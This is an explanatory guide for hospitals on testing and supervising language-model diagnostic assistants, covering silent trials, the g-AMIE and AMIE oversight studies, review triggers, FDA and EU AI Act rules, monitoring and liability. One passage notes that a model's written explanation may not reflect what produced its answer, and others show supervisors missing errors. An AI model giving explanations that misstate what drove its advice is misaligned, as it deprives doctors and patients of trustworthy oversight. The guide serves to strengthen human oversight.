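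A hospital should freeze the assistant's version during a silent trial and decide beforehand who will act if a reviewer notices something dangerous flagged in the hidden output. If doctors would normally type requests to the assistant, software has to write them from the patient record instead, because doctors don't use the assistant during the trial. These requests will be more uniform than real ones.

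A silent trial also cannot show whether doctors will use the assistant. In *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a 2026 pilot in an emergency department, the system caused no safety problems, but doctors used it less and less over four weeks.

### What a report should contain

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first small-scale use of AI decision support in live care, can help a hospital read a vendor's evidence and write up its own. It calls for reports to describe who used the system, how it fitted into their work, how often they agreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes an evaluation of this kind, the emergency-department pilot of a system called SHAKED.

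Under the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, researchers studying language models should report the model's name, version and last training date, the prompts and settings, how they processed the output and defined the outcome, and how well their measure matches human judgement. Not every item applies to every study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) marks the item on prompts and settings "Not Required" in its completed checklist. A hospital still needs those details to repeat the test.

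Studies of medical AI often leave out details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images. Only 27% adequately reported which version of the AI they used, 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and 22% calculated how many cases they needed. A completed checklist makes such gaps visible, but it doesn't show that a study was well designed.

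### When the vendor changes the model

*Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* points out that hospitals do not control when commercial models change. Test results apply only to the version and settings tested, so the contract should require notice of changes and time to test them. How much of the testing to repeat depends on the change.

| What changed | What to test again |
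|---|---|
| The model or its version | Everything, including a short silent trial, with a paired comparison against the old version |
| The standing instructions or reasoning setting | All five paired tests, calibration and stability |
| The reference sources it searches | Retention of dangerous diseases, and whether its citations are real |
| The hospital's record format, laboratory units or data feed | A short silent trial |
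| The model that grades the answers | The grader, against doctors' marks; then regrade the old answers |

A change in the reasoning setting calls for as much caution as a new model, because changing that setting made some models in the MedEVM benchmark answer too early in nearly every case. The hospital should keep the old version's answers so it can still make the paired comparison after the vendor withdraws that version. It should not change the grader at the same time as the assistant, or it won't know which change moved the scores. If a vendor won't say which version is running, the hospital can't tell whether its test still applies, which is reason enough to refuse the assistant.

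## Supervising the assistant in use and assigning responsibility

An assistant that has passed a hospital's tests will still make mistakes with patients. Hospitals usually guard against these by requiring a doctor to approve the assistant's advice. This rule only helps if the doctor can find an error before approving the advice.

Suppose the doctor of the man with the fever opens a draft that reads "Endocarditis. Continue antibiotics", with a button marked "Approve". She can tell from the draft alone whether the advice makes sense, but not whether it is correct. To find an error, she needs the original culture report, the notes, and the chance to examine him or ask him something nobody has asked. She also needs time to do this and the authority to reject the draft and order another test without anyone's permission. If she approves the draft, the record should name the diagnoses that are still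 open and the findings that would make them more likely, so that the doctor on the next shift doesn't take endocarditis as settled.

Google has tested two ways of organising supervision with versions of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients by text chat.

### Reviewing every answer before the patient sees it

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It takes the patient's history but may not tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment. It works as follows:

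1. g-AMIE interviews the patient, forms a provisional differential, and asks questions that could separate the diagnoses on it.
2. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.
3. g-AMIE writes a note with the findings, the differential and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A supervising physician later reads the note next to the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

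Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. An early-career primary care physician and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant also took a history in each scenario, and they too had to withhold medical advice. The supervisors didn't know who or what had taken each history.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
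| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The comparison favours g-AMIE because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. On the other hand, g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much less capable than the models of December 2026.

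The results for the supervisors were less encouraging. Independent physicians judged that the supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20.

The supervisors probably missed some errors. A grading program marked g-AMIE's leading diagnosis as wrong in 11 cases, but the supervisors held back only four messages. Even if those four messages and the four improved diagnoses came from eight different cases among the 11, three wrong leading diagnoses would have passed review.

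Part of the explanation may be that the supervisors were editing for other purposes, such as brevity. They often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its justification for the differential. Deleting the justification makes a note quicker to read but removes the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which the next doctor will need if the results conflict. The independent physicians may also have disagreed with the supervisors about what a good note should contain.

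In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A supervisor who read only the note would have found the reasoning convincing, because the pain that contradicted it was recorded only in the transcript. The transcript can also be incomplete, because it can't contain the answer to a question that g-AMIE never asked.

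In interviews, the supervisors said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate care and to contact the patient directly. They also found the reviews hard work, although each took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

### Watching the conversation live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, published in March 2026, reports on AMIE's use with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible, for them to discuss with their doctor. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

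A physician watched every conversation over a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. This supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
- significant distress caused by the AI;
- a potential for clinical harm;
- a request from the patient to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to review all the data.

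The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, so a hospital that counted only stops would have recorded no interventions. But they stepped in with remarks three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct a surgery date that AMIE had placed in the future.

There were no stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. It could be higher in other patients, because clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two further patients got through this screening but had to leave the study during the chat, because their real concern differed from the reason they had given when booking and was one the study excluded.

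AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who then saw a doctor. The diagnosis was among the first three for 75% and came first for 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's differentials and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

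The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Three physicians established the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But the doctors who wrote in those charts had received AMIE's list before the visit, and in 52 of the 98 patients no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE's suggestion influenced the doctor, it could have become the diagnosis AMIE was scored against. Accuracy tended to be higher in these 52 patients, although that may be because their complaints were easier to diagnose.

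The study also shows how supervision can fail at the handover. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. A hospital can't count a doctor as a safeguard if the doctor gets the information too late.

### Reviewing only the cases that need it

Live monitoring takes one doctor per conversation, so it suits a trial better than everyday use. Vedadi and colleagues describe some services with looser arrangements. With Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth platform Alan Health, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

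A hospital could similarly send a doctor only the cases in which the assistant's reported confidence is low or its diagnoses differ from the doctor's own list. The invented example below shows how much the choice of trigger for review matters. In it, the assistant is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewers have 50 hours.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers reviewed | Share the reviewer catches | Errors caught |
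|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 cases for 3 minutes each | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Review 200 cases for 15 minutes each, good trigger | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Review 200 cases for 15 minutes each, useless trigger | 20 | 80% | 16 |

A trigger for review is useful only if the cases it flags are more likely than the rest to contain errors. Reviewers can then look properly at each flagged case and catch more errors in the same time.

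Low confidence may be useless as a trigger in some assistants. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. The probabilities from GPT-6 Luna in the rheumatology study were much more informative. Because assistants differ in this way, a hospital has to test its own before relying on its confidence.

Disagreement between the doctor and the assistant is a better trigger in principle, but only if the doctor has written a list of diagnoses before seeing the assistant's. It also misses every case in which both make the same mistake. Whatever the trigger, reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged cases. In the example with the good trigger, 40 of the 800 unflagged cases are wrong, so a sample of 60 would contain about three errors.

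| Arrangement | Can it stop an error before the patient is affected? | Main weakness | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release (g-AMIE) | Yes | Reviewers may approve too readily, and they see only what the assistant asked | Diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Live monitoring (AMIE in the clinic) | Yes, if the supervisor spots the error at once | One doctor per conversation | The first weeks with real patients |
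| Rating each reply within minutes (Mo) | Not necessarily | Doctors must always be available | Lower-risk complaints |
| Review on a trigger | Only in flagged cases | Confident errors and shared errors go unseen | After a local test of the trigger |

When test results conflict, a doctor should review the case before anyone acts on the assistant's advice, whatever confidence the assistant reports. Software can detect some of these conflicts from the record, for instance when two reports of the same scan disagree.

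### When US law treats an assistant as a medical device

The law affects how much of this supervision a vendor has to support. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of those criteria. The agency issued this guidance, which isn't legally binding, on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

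An assistant must meet all four criteria to be exempt.

| Criterion | May be exempt | Remains a device |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't process medical images, signals or patterns | Reads the radiologist's written report | Reads the scan itself, or a heart tracing |
| It works with medical information | Uses symptoms, laboratory values and clinical guidelines | Uses raw genetic sequence data |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Gives a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses or tests | Advises patients, or tells the doctor what to do |
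| The professional can independently review the basis of its advice | Shows its inputs, its sources and what is missing | Raises an alarm for sepsis, when there is no time to review |

The same assistant could therefore be exempt for one task and a device for another. If it uses written reports to rank diagnoses for the man with the fever, it may be exempt. If it also interprets the ultrasound scan of his heart, that function is a device. Its advice to start blood thinners for the woman with the possible clot in her lung could well count as time-critical, which would make that function a device even if it used only text.

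The fourth criterion is the most relevant to this section. The FDA recommends that vendors meet it by stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed and validated it, and on what data. The FDA also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected information for each patient. However, the criterion concerns what the vendor intends the software to make possible. It doesn't require anyone to show that doctors review the advice, and the g-AMIE results suggest that providing the material for a review doesn't guarantee a good review.

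The FDA's 2026 guidance is more relaxed than its predecessor about software that gives a single answer. According to NAMSA's summary of the earlier version, *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA warned that a single output, unlike a list of options, could cause automation bias. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is an assistant that names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable".

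This is a weak safeguard against premature closure because the assistant itself estimates how likely the alternatives are. A model that settles on a diagnosis too early, as many did in the MedEVM benchmark, would omit the alternatives just when the doctor needed to see them. A hospital can avoid this problem by requiring a list of alternatives in every case, which the guidance allows.

The FDA issued the January revisions without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes that are more than minor.

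### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act has a more direct rule on supervision. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
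- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. Hospitals must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove anyone is in control. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

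Medical AI doesn't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Two new dates are in circulation, and it is easy to pick the wrong one:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
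| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the same dates. For a diagnostic assistant that is a medical device, the relevant date is normally 2 August 2028. That date applies only if an outside body must assess that type of device, because this requirement makes its AI high-risk under this route. The EU's separate medical device rules apply in the meantime.

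Systems on the market before the deadline don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This could matter a great deal for assistants built on language models, which vendors update often. The regulation's introductory text doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, so a hospital should ask the vendor for its position in writing.

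The rules may change again before 2028. Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), complained that medical devices did not get the exemption given to industrial AI. The Commission can now limit AI Act requirements that duplicate equally protective device rules. Its December 2025 proposal to revise device law would go further and make the device rules the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

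Even when Article 14 applies, making doctors aware of automation bias won't be enough to protect patients. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output, but planted errors still misled them. The duty to give reviewers authority and support is likely to help more, provided the hospital also gives them time.

### Does a written explanation count as a basis for review?

A vendor could argue that its assistant meets the American criterion because it explains every diagnosis in plain language, but a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Whether that matters depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means.

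On one reading, the basis for a recommendation is the evidence that supports it. A doctor can look up and judge that evidence even if something else produced the model's answer.

On the other reading, the basis includes how the software got from this patient's data to this output. Parts of the guidance support this. The FDA says that understanding how the logic was applied to the patient helps the professional. Its example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor can't tell which key variables influenced the recommendations. An explanation that left out a decisive remark in a referral letter would mislead the doctor about what influenced the output.

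The FDA guidance doesn't mention chains of thought or specify how accurately an explanation must describe the model's workings, so it is legally unclear whether a model's account of its own reasoning qualifies. Even if it does, it can't be enough on its own, because the FDA also recommends disclosing the inputs, the validation results and any missing data, and the model's account doesn't reliably supply any of these. The EU's requirement that supervisors be able to interpret the output correctly raises the same problem.

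The first reading is more useful for patient safety, but the doctor must also be able to reach a conclusion from the original evidence without relying on the assistant's selection of it. A good explanation links each claim to the result it came from and lists the findings that don't fit. The doctor should also have access to everything the assistant left out. A vendor that claims the explanation shows how the model works should support that claim with tests such as deleting a finding or planting a hint.

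Showing doctors more of the model's reasoning doesn't easily solve the problem of supervising it. The researchers in the Boston clinic didn't show doctors AMIE's reasoning traces because the traces were too long to read before a visit. They also doubt that the traces would have improved the doctors' diagnoses, since AMIE's confidence didn't track its accuracy.

### Monitoring after launch

A silent trial shows how an assistant performs before anyone acts on its advice. Once doctors use the assistant, the hospital has to find out whether its errors reach patients. The override rate, the share of recommendations that doctors reject, is a poor measure of safety, although software can count it automatically. In a hypothetical example, two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

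| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Correct advice rejected | 20 | 90 |
| **Override rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 90 |

The wards have the same override rate, but more than four times as much wrong advice gets through on Ward B. In a real example from the g-AMIE study, supervisors sent 93.3% of the messages drafted by g-AMIE and the same share of those drafted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although the leading diagnosis was right much more often in g-AMIE's cases. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, since the assistant may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking.

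Overturned diagnoses are more informative. The hospital can copy the Boston clinic's method and have doctors who haven't seen the assistant's output review charts after a fixed period, such as eight weeks. They should review a random sample of patients as well as those who came back, because a wrong diagnosis that everyone accepts may never be tested again. For each overturned diagnosis, the reviewers compare what the assistant suggested, what the doctor first thought and what the doctor finally decided, to determine whether the assistant caused the error or failed to prevent it.

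The hospital needs a rule for when a bad month should prompt an investigation. Suppose reviewers normally find four overturned diagnoses a month in which the assistant's advice was wrong. Chance alone will produce nine or more in about 2% of months, so a hospital that investigates at nine would have a false alarm in roughly one year out of four. If the true rate doubled to eight a month, the hospital would reach that threshold in only 41% of months, and would have about a 79% chance of reaching it within three months. (These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur.) Each missed heart attack or other dangerous error deserves its own investigation, whatever the monthly count.

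Supervising the assistant and assigning responsibility both require a record of which model gave the advice. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected a minimal loss of performance, but the overall accuracy figures combine results from patients who talked to different models. A hospital that doesn't log such a change could spend weeks looking for the cause of a rise in errors.

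For each recommendation, the log should contain:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Model version, standing instructions and reasoning setting | To connect a change in errors with a change in the assistant |
| The full request and answer | To see which findings the assistant had and which it left out |
| The doctor's own differential, if written first | To measure disagreement and show who changed their mind |
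| What the doctor did, and why | To distinguish a considered override from a click |
| Alternatives still open, and what would revive them | To prevent the next doctor from treating the case as closed |
| The later diagnosis | To find out who was right |

Staff also need an easy way to report incidents, including errors that someone caught in time. The three remarks by the Boston supervisors would all belong in such a system. Staff should also be able to report that a dangerous disease was missing from the list, which is easy to overlook when nothing visibly went wrong. Someone must have the authority to switch off the assistant, or one of its functions, during an investigation, and wards need a plan for working without it.

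In the EU, Article 26 will also require users of high-risk systems to tell the provider about relevant problems, and providers will need a plan for monitoring their products after launch. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. In the United States, an assistant that meets all four criteria isn't subject to the FDA's device rules, so more of the monitoring falls to the hospital.

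### Who may be liable

Who must compensate a patient injured by wrong advice depends on each country's law of negligence and product liability, and several parties may share responsibility. The FDA's guidance and Articles 14 and 26 do not settle the question.

The doctor is the most exposed to liability because she makes the decision and signs for it. g-AMIE is deliberately designed so that the supervising physician remains accountable for the diagnosis and the plan. In a negligence claim, a court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Following the assistant's recommendation is unlikely to be a complete defence if she could have found the error in the record. Rejecting correct advice without good reason could also count against her.

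The hospital may be responsible for how it chose the assistant and organised the work. A claim could depend on whether the hospital tested the assistant, trained the staff, acted on earlier incidents and gave reviewers enough time. Requiring a doctor to check every answer does little to protect a hospital that schedules only 30 seconds per check.

The vendor may be liable if the product was defective or its instructions were misleading. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to earlier ones.

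Suppose the woman with the possible clot was given blood thinners on the assistant's advice, suffered a serious bleed, and turned out never to have had a clot. If the second radiologist's report was in the record and her doctor didn't open it, scrutiny would focus on the doctor. If the hospital's software hadn't passed that report to the assistant or shown it to the doctor, the hospital and its suppliers would bear more responsibility. If the assistant had received the report and left it out of a summary that the vendor advertised as complete, the claim against the vendor would be stronger.

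The log would help establish which of these happened. It would also protect a doctor who had weighed the evidence carefully but turned out to be wrong, by showing which alternatives she had kept open and why she acted when she did. Before signing a contract, the hospital should check whether it can obtain the vendor's logs after an injury and whether the terms shift the vendor's liability onto the hospital or its doctors.
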